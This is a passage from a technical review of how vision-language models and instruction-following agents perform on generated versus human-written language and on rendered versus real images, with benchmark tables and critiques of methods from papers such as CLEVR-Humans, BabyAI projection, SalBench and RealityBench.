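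InternVL3 and the other two vision-language models that write answers scored much higher on colour swaps, at 82% or more. This suggests that the failure at three objects is due more to the matching method than to vision-language models in general. The three models still scored at least 20 points below people on every confusion test.

### Realistic scenes help with position and hurt colour

For some concepts, both the plain and the realistic picture passed the checks, so Sbrolli and colleagues could compare them. They had 15,274 such pairs for colour with two objects and 17,345 for position. The table shows how the accuracy of the 20 contrastive models changed from the plain pictures to the realistic ones.

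| Test with two objects | Change across the 20 models (points) |
|---|---|
| Colour, swap | between −3 and +2 |
| Colour, confusion | between −11 and −2 |
| Position, swap | between +5 and +17 |

Every model improved on position. The loss on colour is clear only on the confusion test, where every model did worse. On the swap test, most SigLIP models did slightly worse and the CLIP models did slightly better, so the paper's conclusion that context makes models worse at matching colours to objects is too broad.

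Sbrolli and colleagues suggest that a realistic scene gives a model clues about layout but also adds other colours to the picture. The experiment can't confirm this, because the caption changes along with the picture. The more natural sentences may have been easier for the models to match, or the backgrounds may have helped. Separating the two effects would require pairing realistic backgrounds with plain captions, and plain backgrounds with natural captions.

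Another possibility is that the true captions describe more likely arrangements. To test this, Sbrolli and colleagues asked Gemma to pick the true caption without seeing the picture. With two captions to choose from, it was right 51.2% of the time, about the same as guessing.

### When models write the test and mark it

*Sleep Walk* (Rawal, Ravva and colleagues, 2026) goes further than Auto-Comp by using models at every stage. A 3D generation model turns written descriptions of places into 2,472 indoor and outdoor scenes. A Qwen3 vision-language model is shown each scene and writes nine instructions at three levels of difficulty, such as "Walk from the bookshelf to the wall-mounted lamp". The model under test must then produce a path as a series of coordinates.

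GPT-5 mini scores each path from an overhead view of the scene with the path drawn on it. It gives scores from 1 to 5 for starting in the right place, reaching the goal, avoiding obstacles and not making detours. The researchers divide the scores by 5.

| What the judge marked | Qwen3-VL | Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting in the right place | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
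| Reaching the goal | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Avoiding obstacles | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Not making detours | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The lowest mark is 1 out of 5, so the scale starts at 0.20. Qwen3-VL's score of 0.20 for reaching the goal therefore means it got the lowest mark almost every time.

GPT-5 mini came first on all four measures, but it was also the judge. A model may favour paths like its own, and if it misreads a scene the same way when planning a path and when judging one, it will approve its own mistake. Rawal and colleagues did not compare its judgments with human ones, and say they use it as a consistent measuring instrument, not as a source of ground truth.

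One of their examples suggests that the judge is lenient. For the instruction about the bookshelf and the lamp, they found that all three paths ran over or too close to one of the objects, so a walker would have hit it. Yet the models' average marks for avoiding obstacles were between 0.84 and 0.91. With a scene record, a program could have measured exactly how far the path was from each object.

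SleepWalk's ranking is therefore weak evidence. However, SleepWalk also finds that models draw plausible paths more easily than they locate the right goal, which is consistent with the failures on position in CIVET and Auto-Comp.

### The models of late 2026

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025. The best controlled test of newer ones is *Give the Model a Finger*, by Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026). Their program draws black dots on a white background, in regular rows, at random or in clusters. They measured the largest number of dots up to which each model counts exactly right at least 80% of the time. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the last column gives accuracy on a set of 50 pictures with up to 60 dots.

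| Model | Exact up to | Range | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 dots | 100–200 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 dots | 50–200 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 dots | 6–50 | 72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 dots | 3–12 | 48 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 dots | 6–15 | 54 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 dots | 3–20 | 66 |

All nine models tested were close to perfect at counting up to four dots, but their accuracy varied widely beyond that. The strongest Gemini models no longer have the trouble with five or ten objects that GPT-4.1 had in 2025, but several other 2026 models still do. Dots are simpler than chess pieces, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. Even the two best models gave the exact count for only about half of the photographs with 8 to 80 objects.

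Jia and colleagues also let the models put numbered marks on the picture as they counted. The program has the position of every dot, so it can check whether each mark is on an unmarked dot, an already marked dot, or empty space, and which dots the model missed. Across dots and photographs, Gemini 3.7 Flash missed about 15 objects in 100 and GPT-5 mini missed 79. Marking rarely helped, and GPT-5 mini's accuracy on dots fell from 48% to 18% because it could not place the marks precisely.

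In another experiment, the researchers secretly removed one of the model's correct marks or added a mark before showing the model the picture again. Models that pointed precisely changed their answers to match the marks, which shows that they were reading the total from the marks instead of counting again.

In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) used fixed datasets to compare GPT-6 Astra with five other models and with published human scores.

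| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6 | 78.5 | 94.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in flat images | 96.0 | 79.3 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in 3D or across several views | 89.6 | 75.2 | 66.8 | 94.1 |

GPT-6 Astra matches people on spatial questions about flat images, so the failures on "left of" and "above" seen in 2024 have probably disappeared in the strongest model. It still trails people by 11 points on counting. Smaller models remain unreliable even on simple drawings. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered only about 71% of Zhou's generated questions about shapes on a 4 by 4 grid.

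Models still sometimes answer from what they expect to see, as Llama 4 Scout did with the small chessboard. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests this with pictures such as a pink tiger and a one-legged dog. If a model gets such a picture wrong but can use the same visual evidence elsewhere, the error comes from its expectations, not its vision. The study reports that including examples in the prompt can help.

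Removing the evidence is an even more direct test. The medical study mentioned above erases a lesion from an image, leaves the rest unchanged, and then asks about the lesion again. It reports that models' answers persist after the lesion is gone. It compares models including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5.

There is less recent evidence on matching colours to objects than on any other ability. No published test with generated pictures seems to cover it for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so the latest controlled scores come from InternVL3 and other 2025 models, which made few mistakes with swapped colours and many with repeated ones.

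## Generated language compared with human language

A generator builds its sentences from a fixed grammar, so a model can handle all of them and still fail when a person asks for the same thing in other words. SAILx's templates, for example, reproduce only about 43% of the directions that people wrote for the SAIL mazes. Coverage figures don't show how much worse a model performs on the remaining sentences, so researchers train a model on generated language and test it on sentences that people wrote for the same scenes or tasks.

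### The 2020 critique

In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) argue against relying on generated language. Bahdanau had earlier helped create BabyAI. The three ask whether a better benchmark score leads to a more useful system when people operate that system through language, as they do with voice assistants and household robots. They borrow the term ecological validity from psychology, where it means how far a finding holds in naturally occurring situations.

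De Vries and colleagues describe an ideal procedure and five common departures from it, the first of which is synthetic language. In the ideal procedure, researchers first find people who need help with a task. A hidden human operator then plays the system while these people talk to it. The researchers train a model on the recorded conversations, and the same kind of people try it.

BabyAI's grammar can produce an enormous number of instructions, but it uses only a few dozen words. Its designers also had to restrict "and", "then" and "after you" to keep the instructions readable. CFQ, another generated dataset, has looser limits. One of its questions is grammatical but hard to follow, asking whether someone's sibling married one person, influenced three people who worked on a certain film, and influenced yet another person.

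Generated language also rarely uses pronouns. In "pick up my shoes, then bring them to the living room", the listener has to work out that "them" means the shoes. A template contains a pronoun like this only if its author included one, as in CLEVR. Conversations are harder still, because a pronoun can refer to something from an earlier turn. Most dialogue generators write each turn separately, so the turns don't fit together well. In one generated conversation, a customer changes the same restaurant booking four times in a row.

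De Vries and colleagues also object to artificial tasks, even when people write the language. In Room2Room, a robot follows detailed directions to a random place in a building. A household robot would more often have to fetch something, and its owner would probably not give it turn-by-turn directions. The same objection applies to SAIL and SAILx.

They concede that artificial tasks can be a good playground for "conceptual advances in learning and modelling methods", but consider them unsuitable for incremental research because nobody knows whether a small improvement will carry over to a real application. This is close to Kuhnle's view that a half-point gain on a test of an ability means little.

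The critique rests on examples and includes no measurements of its own. It also applies to many human-written datasets. For example, sighted workers wrote the VQA questions to try to stump a robot, although one purpose of the task was to help blind people.

### Human questions about CLEVR pictures

The gap between generated and human language can be very large. *Unnatural Language Processing* (Marzoev, Madden and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2018 drone-instruction study by Blukis and colleagues, in which a model trained on generated instructions scored over 54 points lower than one trained on instructions from real users. The figure alone doesn't show which features of the human instructions caused the difference.

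CLEVR allows a closer comparison of generated and human questions, because the pictures come from the same program and only the questions differ. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues asked online workers to write questions about CLEVR pictures that a smart robot would find hard. The workers first saw some of CLEVR's own questions and could use only answers that occur in CLEVR. Three other workers answered each question, and the researchers dropped questions that most of the three got wrong. This left about 32,000 questions, one per picture, with 17,817 for training and 7,145 for testing.

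The next table combines their results with those in *FiLM* (2017) and *MDETR* (2021). MDETR learns to find the objects a text mentions, and its language part was already trained on ordinary text. The third column gives accuracy on the human questions for models trained only on CLEVR, and the last column gives accuracy after further training on the human questions.

| Model | Generated questions | Human questions | Human questions, after further training |
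|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 47.0 | 27.5 | 36.5 |
| Attention, improved version | 73.2 | 50.4 | 57.6 |
| Predicted programs and modules | 95.4 | 54.0 | 66.6 |
| FiLM | 97.7 | 56.6 | 75.9 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 57.4 | 81.5 |
| NS-VQA | 99.8 | not reported | 67.8 |
| MDETR | 99.7 | 59.9 | 81.7 |

Accuracy rose by 26.5 points from the attention model to MDETR on the generated questions, but by only 9.5 points on the human ones. The four models that had nearly solved CLEVR and have a score in the third column each got at least 40% of the human questions wrong.

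Much of the lost accuracy was due to language. Training FiLM further on the human questions raised its accuracy by 19 points, although this changed only the part of the model that processes the question, not the visual part. The set of human training questions was about 2.5% the size of CLEVR's training set, which has 700,000 questions.

Other human questions involve concepts that CLEVR's programs cannot express. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018), which introduced MAC, lists hidden objects, unique objects, relative distances and superlatives among them. The FiLM paper includes a question about which shape is reflected in a large cube. After further training, FiLM could handle reflections and superlatives but still had trouble with hypothetical questions, such as which shape would be most common if all the cubes were removed.

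Johnson and colleagues give the example "What color is the object with a unique shape?" Their model has no module for uniqueness, so it would have to count the objects of each shape and pick the shape that occurs once, which would require a loop. NS-VQA, which also runs a fixed set of operations, has the best score on CLEVR but scored well below FiLM on questions written by people. People also use "left" and "right" differently from CLEVR, so a model can apply CLEVR's definition perfectly and still answer a person's question incorrectly.

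Showing the workers CLEVR questions and limiting the answers probably made their questions more like the generated ones, while asking for hard questions probably made them stranger than the questions people normally ask. The 40-point gap could therefore be larger or smaller for questions from people who wanted to know something about a picture.

### Translating human sentences into generated ones

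Marzoev and colleagues proposed leaving the trained model as it is and changing the sentence. Their method replaces each human sentence with the generated sentence closest to it in meaning, then gives that to the model. In symbols,

*f*(*x*) = *f̃*(π(*x*))

where *x* is the human sentence, π(*x*) is the closest generated sentence, *f̃* is the model trained only on generated language, and *f* is the complete system. They call π a projection.

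To find the closest sentence, they use BERT, a network pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text, which turns each word into a list of 768 numbers that depends on its context. They average the lists for all the words in a sentence. The distance between two sentences with averages *u* and *v* is

δ(*u*, *v*) = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. Suppose, with invented lists of just two numbers, that the human sentence has (3, 4) and two generated sentences have (4, 3) and (0, 5). The first distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 and the second is 1 − 20/25 = 0.2, so the program picks the first sentence.

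BabyAI has too many sentences to compare them all each time, so the program builds the closest one step by step. Marzoev and colleagues give the example "I want the dark blue crate adjacent to the opening".

1. The program compares the whole sentence with the grammar's basic patterns, leaving their slots blank. The closest is "put the ... next to ...".
2. It picks out the noun phrases in the human sentence, "the dark blue crate" and "the opening".
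3. It fills each slot with the generated phrase closest to one of these, which should give "the blue box" and "the door".
4. The agent receives "put the blue box next to the door" and carries it out as it would any other BabyAI instruction.

An average over a whole sentence can obscure which colour belongs to which object. The average for "Go through the yellow door and pick up the red ball" is close to the average for the same sentence with the colours swapped. The researchers therefore also pair the noun phrases of the two sentences being compared and add the distance between the phrases in each pair, multiplied by a weight α. If α is too high, the program may choose "put the red ball next to the yellow door", which has the right objects but the wrong action.

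They first tested the method on Overnight, a collection of eight datasets of questions about subjects such as calendars and recipes. The model must turn each question into a formal query, without any pictures. One person asked to see "the meeting starting latest in the day", where the grammar generates "meeting that has the largest start time". The table shows the percentage of human questions that each system turned into exactly the right query.

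| Dataset | Basic network, generated data | Network with BERT, generated data | Projection, generated data | Network with BERT, human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 27 | 60 | 47 | 63 |
| Blocks | 8 | 21 | 27 | 26 |
| Calendar | 22 | 31 | 32 | 37 |
| Housing | 16 | 31 | 36 | 29 |
| Pubs | 24 | 34 | 34 | 44 |
| Recipes | 21 | 36 | 49 | 53 |
| Restaurants | 23 | 36 | 43 | 43 |
| Social | 7 | 31 | 28 | 42 |
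| Mean | 19 | 35 | 37 | 42 |

Projection nearly doubled the basic network's average and matched or beat training on human questions in three datasets. It beat the network with BERT in only five of the eight datasets, with an average lead of two points, although Marzoev and colleagues describe it as consistently better than the other systems trained on generated data. Most of the improvement seems to come from BERT, whichever way the system uses it. The best average in the table is only 42%.

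For BabyAI, online workers watched videos of an agent completing a mission and wrote about 5,000 instructions that would make a robot do the same, without seeing the original commands. An agent trained only on generated instructions completed 56% of the missions that people had described. Projection raised this to 59%, or 63% when noun phrases were also matched. Further training on 2,048 human examples reached 59%, and building BERT into the agent lowered its score to 54%. The results do not include an agent without instructions, so it is unclear how much of the 56% came from understanding the language.

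Projection works only if the grammar contains a sentence with the same meaning. One worker wrote "drive around and put the yellow block beside the top door" for the generated instruction "put a yellow box next to a gray door". Projection can turn "block" into "box", but BabyAI's few location phrases, such as "on your left", don't include "top". Given a question about a reflection in a CLEVR image, projection would return the nearest question in CLEVR's grammar, and the model would confidently answer the wrong question.

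### Agents with a pretrained language encoder

In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) built BERT into their agent and got much better results with it than Marzoev and colleagues did. The agent learns by trial and error in a simulated 3D room, using only template instructions. BERT's weights stay fixed throughout so that it doesn't adapt to the templates and lose what it learned from ordinary text.

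In the "find" task, the agent must lift the correct one of two objects after an instruction such as "Find a pillow". In the "put" task, it must place one of three objects on a bed or a tray. People also described the same objects and actions in their own words. For the "find" task, the templates contain 82 different words and the human descriptions contain 557. For the "put" task, the templates contain 19 and the human descriptions 180.

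Some agents also trained on instructions with typing errors, which the program made by giving each letter a 1% chance of being replaced by a neighbouring one on the keyboard. The table shows success rates in percent. The agents that read "word pieces" split rare or misspelt words into familiar fragments, as BERT does.

| Agent's language part | "Find", templates | "Find", human | "Put", templates | "Put", human |
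|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50 | 50 | 17 | 17 |
| From scratch, whole words | 91 | 61 | 99 | 36 |
| From scratch, word pieces | 89 | 66 | 98 | 42 |
| From scratch, word pieces, typing errors | 86 | 69 | 97 | 56 |
| BERT, averaged | 93 | 76 | 99 | 49 |
| BERT with an extra trained layer, typing errors | 89 | 73 | 98 | 70 |
| People | | 75 | | 69 |

All the agents nearly mastered the "put" templates but scored between 36% and 70% on human instructions. On this task, training with typing errors helped an agent without BERT more than BERT alone did, so much of the gap came from spelling. BERT's contribution is clearer when both nouns are replaced with synonyms, as when "Put a mug on the tray" becomes "Put a cup on the box". In that test, the whole-word agent succeeded 3% of the time, the agent with averaged BERT 57%, and the best agent 70%.

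The best agents did about as well as people following the same kind of instructions. The human figures come from only five testers with twenty episodes, so they could easily be off by nine points or more. People also failed for reasons that no agent could overcome, such as being told to "Put a toy on the bed" when every object in the room might be a toy.

Some of this ambiguity comes from how Hill and colleagues collected the instructions. Each writer saw a room with a single movable object, so "a toy" was enough to identify it, but the agent received the instruction in a room with three movable objects. A person who could see all three would probably have chosen a more precise word. The human instructions also vary mostly in what they call things, since all of them ask the agent to find an object or put one on another.

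### Two descriptions of the same board

Chalamalasetti and colleagues compared the two kinds of language more directly. In their task, a model must arrange coloured washers, screws, nuts and bridges (pieces that span two cells) on an 8 by 8 grid. Each board has two instructions for the same arrangement, one generated from a template and one written by a person. The model writes a short program, which a simulator runs to check the resulting board.

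The templates give the row and column of every piece, as in "Place a blue washer in the 2nd row, 2nd column". For the same board, a person wrote "Add a blue washer below the right side of the bridge". The same arrangement of pieces occurs several times on "regular" boards but never repeats on "simple" ones.

The team tuned several language models on 2,240 template instructions for both kinds of board and tested them on human instructions for 130 new boards of each kind. The table shows the percentage of boards that each model built correctly.

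| Model | Simple boards, before tuning | Simple boards, after | Repetitive boards, before tuning | Repetitive boards, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 78 | 7 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7 | 59 | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 14 | 48 | 20 | 23 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43 | | 25 | |
| GPT-4o | 17 | | 31 | |
| Human | 98 | | 76 | |

Tuning on templates helped a lot on simple boards. On repetitive boards, no tuned model did better than untuned GPT-4o, and all did far worse than the person.

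Llama's small gain on the repetitive boards probably came from learning the answer format rather than from understanding the instructions better. Before tuning, 72% of its answers to human instructions for these boards broke the required format and 7% were correct, which is about one in four of the answers that followed the format. After tuning, every answer followed the format, but only 15% were correct. On simple boards, its answers followed the format from the start, so the rise from 11% to 78% reflects a real improvement.

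The effect of wording is clearest when comparing the template and human instructions for the same boards. Without any tuning, GPT-4o built all the repetitive boards correctly from the templates but only 31% from the human instructions. For Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 86% and 25%. GPT-4o could build these boards, but the human wording lowered its accuracy by 69 points. Part of this drop was again due to format, since 28% of its answers to the human instructions broke the rules, compared with none for the templates.

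Chalamalasetti and colleagues blame the repetition, which makes references ambiguous. On a board with four identical bridges, "below the right side of the bridge" fits four places, so a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time, or one time in sixteen if there are two independent phrases of this kind. People also describe repetitive boards differently, by explaining the pattern and leaving the reader to apply it. The median score for shared wording between the template and the human instruction was 0.36 on simple boards and 0.02 on repetitive ones.

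The two kinds of board also differ in difficulty, so ambiguity may not explain the whole gap in scores. After tuning on repetitive boards alone, most models got only about 60% of them right, even when the instructions came from templates. The human score comes from one annotator, who worked for about 30 hours and also did much worse on the repetitive boards. But this annotator still built 76% of them correctly, so most of the instructions contained enough information.

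Models trained on generated language have little chance to learn to choose the most sensible reading of an ambiguous phrase, because generators such as CLEVR's and ShapeWorld's discard ambiguous examples.

Tuning on templates can even weaken a model's existing abilities. The team also tested the tuned models on TidyBot, which has human instructions for tidying a house. On the part with familiar objects, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B fell from 60% to 0% and CodeLlama 7B from 56% to 3%, while the 32B Qwen model improved from 86% to 94%.

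### What templates leave out

The Minecraft dialogues in *BAP v2* (Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues, 2025) show how far human instructions can be from a template. One player sees a target structure made of coloured blocks and uses a chat window to tell the other how to build it, often sending messages while the other is still building. The model has to predict what the builder does next.

| What people do | Example | Study |
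|---|---|---|
| Use another name for an object | "cushion" for a pillow | Hill and colleagues |
| Make typing errors | "on tthe bed" | Hill and colleagues |
| Refer to something by its position in a picture | "the top door" | Marzoev and colleagues |
| Name a whole shape | "now a yellow 6" | Jayannavar and colleagues |
| Take the listener's viewpoint | "behind the 7 from your perspective" | Jayannavar and colleagues |
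| Comment on a mistake | "too much overlap unfortunately" | Jayannavar and colleagues |

A program can easily add synonyms and typing errors to its templates. It is harder to generate language whose meaning depends on what has already been built, where the listener is standing or what went wrong.

Models trained on human language can still need generated data. Jayannavar and colleagues had only 509 human games, and models trained on these did badly on generated dialogues, even though those were simpler. Adding generated dialogues rich in spatial relations to the training data improved the models on both human and generated dialogues. The best model scored 53.0 on the human games, six points above the previous record, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely the model's actions match the human builder's. The small human dataset apparently had too few examples of basic spatial language.

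### Has pretraining closed the gap?

Pretraining has closed one part of the gap. An agent with BERT could treat "cup" as "mug" even though it had never received an instruction containing "cup". But MDETR, which also has a pretrained language component, beat MAC by only 2.5 points on human CLEVR questions before further training. A pretrained model can easily interpret a new name for a familiar object, but a question about a reflection requires something that models don't learn from CLEVR.

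GPT-4o's results suggest that the remaining difficulty is working out what a person means from an incomplete description. GPT-4o is now an old model, and nobody seems to have published the same paired comparison for the strongest language models of late 2026. The most recent evidence concerns robots.

Robot policies build on large pretrained vision-language models, but their later training uses much narrower language. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, examined several widely used robot datasets and found that many consist of highly repetitive, template-like commands. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, studied what happens when people speak to such robots normally. They showed people videos of tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give to another person.

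Xu and Wu divide each task into events, such as moving one mug to one bin, and each event into an action, an object and a destination. For a task with *K* events, they measure

- coverage of the task, the share of the 3*K* parts that the instruction mentions in some form
- groundedness, the share of the 3*K* parts that it names directly
- decomposition, the number of separate steps in the instruction divided by *K*.

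"Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" describes two events with three parts each, but it leaves out both destinations, so it mentions four of the six parts. An instruction to put everything yellow in the left bin and everything blue in the right one might describe four events, for a mug, a bowl, a cup and a plate. It mentions all twelve parts, but only eight directly, because the robot has to look at the scene to find out which objects are yellow or blue. It has two steps for four events, a decomposition of one half. Someone might also say only "I want the objects sorted by color".

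Xu and Wu found that people compress their instructions more as tasks get longer. This supports de Vries and colleagues' guess that people would give household robots high-level requests. Xu and Wu then tested three policies, including π0.5, on simulated tasks with different forms of instruction. For comparison, they rewrote each task as a list of complete commands in the style of the robot's training data, which in effect made template language the easiest case.

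The policies performed fairly well when they had to look at the scene to identify an object, but much worse when the instruction left out what to do or merged several steps into one, especially in complex tasks. Pretraining therefore helped more with connecting words to objects than with inferring unstated steps. MARCO had the same difficulty in 2006 without its hand-written rules for inferring unstated actions.

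Some failures remained even with complete instructions. The policies were more reliable when they received the commands one at a time instead of all together, and when the arm returned to its starting position before each new command. Some failures on human requests therefore come from how a robot carries out long tasks, and clearer language would not prevent them.

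## Generated images and scenes compared with real ones

Models trained on generated sentences do worse on sentences written by people, and results on generated pictures may likewise not hold for photographs. For example, the neural module network had a large lead on SHAPES but almost none on photographs. Researchers test the same models on both kinds of picture to find out which results carry over.

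### Scores, order and individual errors

Results on generated and real pictures can agree in three ways:

- each model gets about the same score on both
- the models come out in the same order on both
- each model fails on the same items, such as the same arrangement of objects whether a program drew it or someone photographed it.

A test can have one kind of agreement without the others. In this invented example, the order holds but the scores do not.

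| Model | Generated pictures (%) | Photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 62 |
| C | 70 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 41 |

Model A is right far less than 90% of the time on photographs, but either column is enough to choose the best of the four models.

*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) measures both kinds of agreement. For scores, it uses the mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's two scores. Here that is (20 + 18 + 20 + 19)/4, or about 19 points. For order, it uses Spearman's rank correlation,

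ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Every *d* in the table is 0, so ρ is 1. If B and C had swapped places on the photographs, ρ would be 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The paper does not expect a synthetic test to reproduce absolute scores, but it treats the same order of models as the minimum requirement.

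Neither measure captures whether a model makes the same individual errors on generated and real images. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 generated scenes right and also 70 of 100 photographs of the same scenes. If it fails on the same 30 scenes, the generated test has found its weak spots. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, it will get the photographs right for about 21 of the 30 generated scenes it failed. Agreement on individual errors matters most to people who use a generator to learn why a model fails, and measuring it requires generated and real images of the same scenes.

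### Chess scenes rebuilt by hand

Arnould and colleagues made such pairs by rebuilding 80 of their rendered chess scenes with real pieces and photographing them. The set included ten scenes for each number of pieces from one to eight. Eight models counted the pieces in both versions, with six wordings of the prompt.

For each model, the team averaged the results at each number of pieces and correlated the eight averages from the renders with the eight from the photographs. They used Spearman's correlation and Pearson's, which measures how closely paired values follow a straight line. Both were above 0.99 for six of the eight models, although elsewhere the paper says only that they were above 0.9 for six. The Spearman and Pearson correlations were 0.93 and 0.91 for Gemma 3 4B, and 0.64 and 0.75 for Gemma 3 12B. The team links the low values to smaller and less capable models, but size alone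 does not explain them, because the smaller Gemma had higher correlations than the larger one.

These correlations compare each model with itself across different numbers of pieces, so they don't show whether its two scores were equal or whether the models ranked the same in both versions. The team averaged predictions according to the main text but accuracies according to the appendix. If they averaged predictions, a high correlation means little, because a model that counted only half the pieces in every photograph would still give larger numbers for fuller boards and could reach a correlation of 1. If they averaged accuracies, the result is much stronger, because it means the same numbers of pieces were hard in both versions.

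### Gaps in opposite directions

SalBench, from *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a model can identify how one object in a picture differs from the others. The generated pictures are 7 by 7 grids of simple items in which one has a different colour, orientation or size. The photographs show groups of similar everyday objects in which one stands out. The table gives scores from 0 to 100, which are lower when a model names wrong features or leaves out right ones.

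| Model | Generated grids | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 88.8 | 41.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 86.7 | 48.2 |
| Idefics2 8B | 64.3 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 48.7 | 32.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 16.3 | 24.5 |

Dahou and colleagues say the gap is often between 30 and 40 points, but it combines the effect of real pictures with the effect of a harder question. On a grid, the model chooses one of three features, while on a photograph it chooses from seven, and several can be right at once. A model that answered "colour" for every photograph would get the complete answer right about 37% of the time, because only the colour differs in that share of photographs.

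The models ranked in only roughly the same order on the grids and the photographs. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.72 across all 18 models tested without solved examples. The same five models scored highest on both, but Idefics2 ranked seventh on the grids and seventeenth on the photographs.

Generated pictures were harder for models than photographs in Common-O, a benchmark introduced in *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025). Each example shows a model two pictures and asks which objects from a list appear in both. For 45% of the examples, four of the researchers arranged household objects on a floor, counter or blanket and photographed them with their phones. For the rest, a video game engine placed scanned 3D objects at random and rendered the scene from four camera positions. Both kinds have three to seven objects.

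Models generally did worse on the rendered scenes. The gap was smaller for weaker models, but this may be because their scores had little room to fall. Several scored between 1% and 5% overall, and the best scored 35%. Ross and colleagues also made a harder set with 8 to 16 objects per scene, on which no model scored above about 1%. That set contains no photographs, so the effect of the extra objects can't be separated from the effect of the rendering.

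SalBench and Common-O are consistent with each other because their generators changed the pictures in opposite ways. SalBench's grids contain almost nothing except the feature the question is about. Common-O's rendered scenes keep the full task but add strange surfaces and proportions.

### How a newer image model changed the result

The comparison in *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is better controlled. The paper tests knowledge of everyday culture by showing a model a picture of something, such as a food, a sport or a school item, and asking which of four regions it belongs to. The team made the test pictures with image models. To check them, they prepared three pictures for each of 100 facts: one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, one from the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a real one that annotators found on the web. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

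| Model | Real pictures | Older image model | Newer image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 83 | 63 | 81 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 78 | 55 | 76 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 68 | 47 | 67 |
| Mean | 76.3 | 55.0 | 74.7 |

Each model lost at least 20 points on the older pictures and one or two on the newer ones. Since the facts and questions were the same, the pictures must have caused the drop. A finding about "synthetic images" may therefore apply only to the image model that made them.

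With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of four to five points, so the small difference in scores between the newer generated pictures and the real ones could be due to chance. It is still too early to call the two interchangeable. The team gave the image model the region's name along with the object, so the model could have added other regional clues, such as typical clothing or buildings. Real pictures from the web contain such clues too, and some may have been in the models' training data.

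The three models ranked in the same order in all three columns, but they differ widely in ability, and three models can fall into the same order by chance one time in six.

### Do rankings carry over?

*Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) compared seven models on 100 Montreal street scenes, half of them photographs and half realistic images generated by Stable Diffusion XL. Twelve people from seven community organisations described the scenes under 30 headings, such as vegetation, seating and overall impression, and the models filled in the same form. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average agreement with people ranged from 0.16 to 0.31.

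Agreement was slightly lower on the synthetic scenes, but the order of the seven models stayed the same. Mushkani (2026), in *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, adds that the drop occurred for every model. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would match exactly once in 5,040 times on average, so the stable order is unlikely to be luck. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the photographs and synthetic pictures show different places and, as Mushkani points out, generated texture, lighting and composition can change both people's and models' answers.

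Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking of 22 models in *RealityBench*. They rendered scenes of rooftop solar installation and car repair and asked the models to extract what a worker would have to record, such as a measurement on a tape or the characters on a number plate. For three of the questions, they also had real photographs: two private sets of vehicle pictures, and 84 pictures of a tape measure held against everyday objects. They found the true lengths in the tape pictures with a calliper or a person's careful reading.

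The rank correlation between the rendered and real versions was at least 0.63 on each question. If the models' scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.63 means that about 72% of pairs of models come out in the same order on both tests, compared with 50% for unrelated tests. With 22 models, the 95% interval around 0.63 is roughly 0.3 to 0.8. A rendered test with this correlation can separate strong models from weak ones, but a small lead on it is only weak evidence that a model will read real photographs better.

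*4DCodeBench* (Shen, Kovačič and colleagues, 2026) shows the same limit among the strongest current models. Agents received a short video of moving objects, such as a falling cloth or a breaking solid, and had to write a program that rebuilds the scene in 3D. Half of the 200 videos are real footage and half come from physics simulations. The test offers evidence about the gap between generated and real scenes, but it does not measure language understanding, because every agent received the same fixed instruction.

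Real scenes scored lower than simulated ones on two measures that cover all 200 videos. The difference was about 0.9 standard deviations on how closely the rebuilt video looks like the original, and about 0.7 on a model's answers to questions about what happens in the rebuilt video. This may be partly because agents draw their scenes with graphics software, which can probably match a simulated video more easily than camera footage.

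Shen and colleagues also measured how similar the rebuilt 3D shapes were to those in the first frame of the video. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table shows six of the 18 entries, several of which are the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

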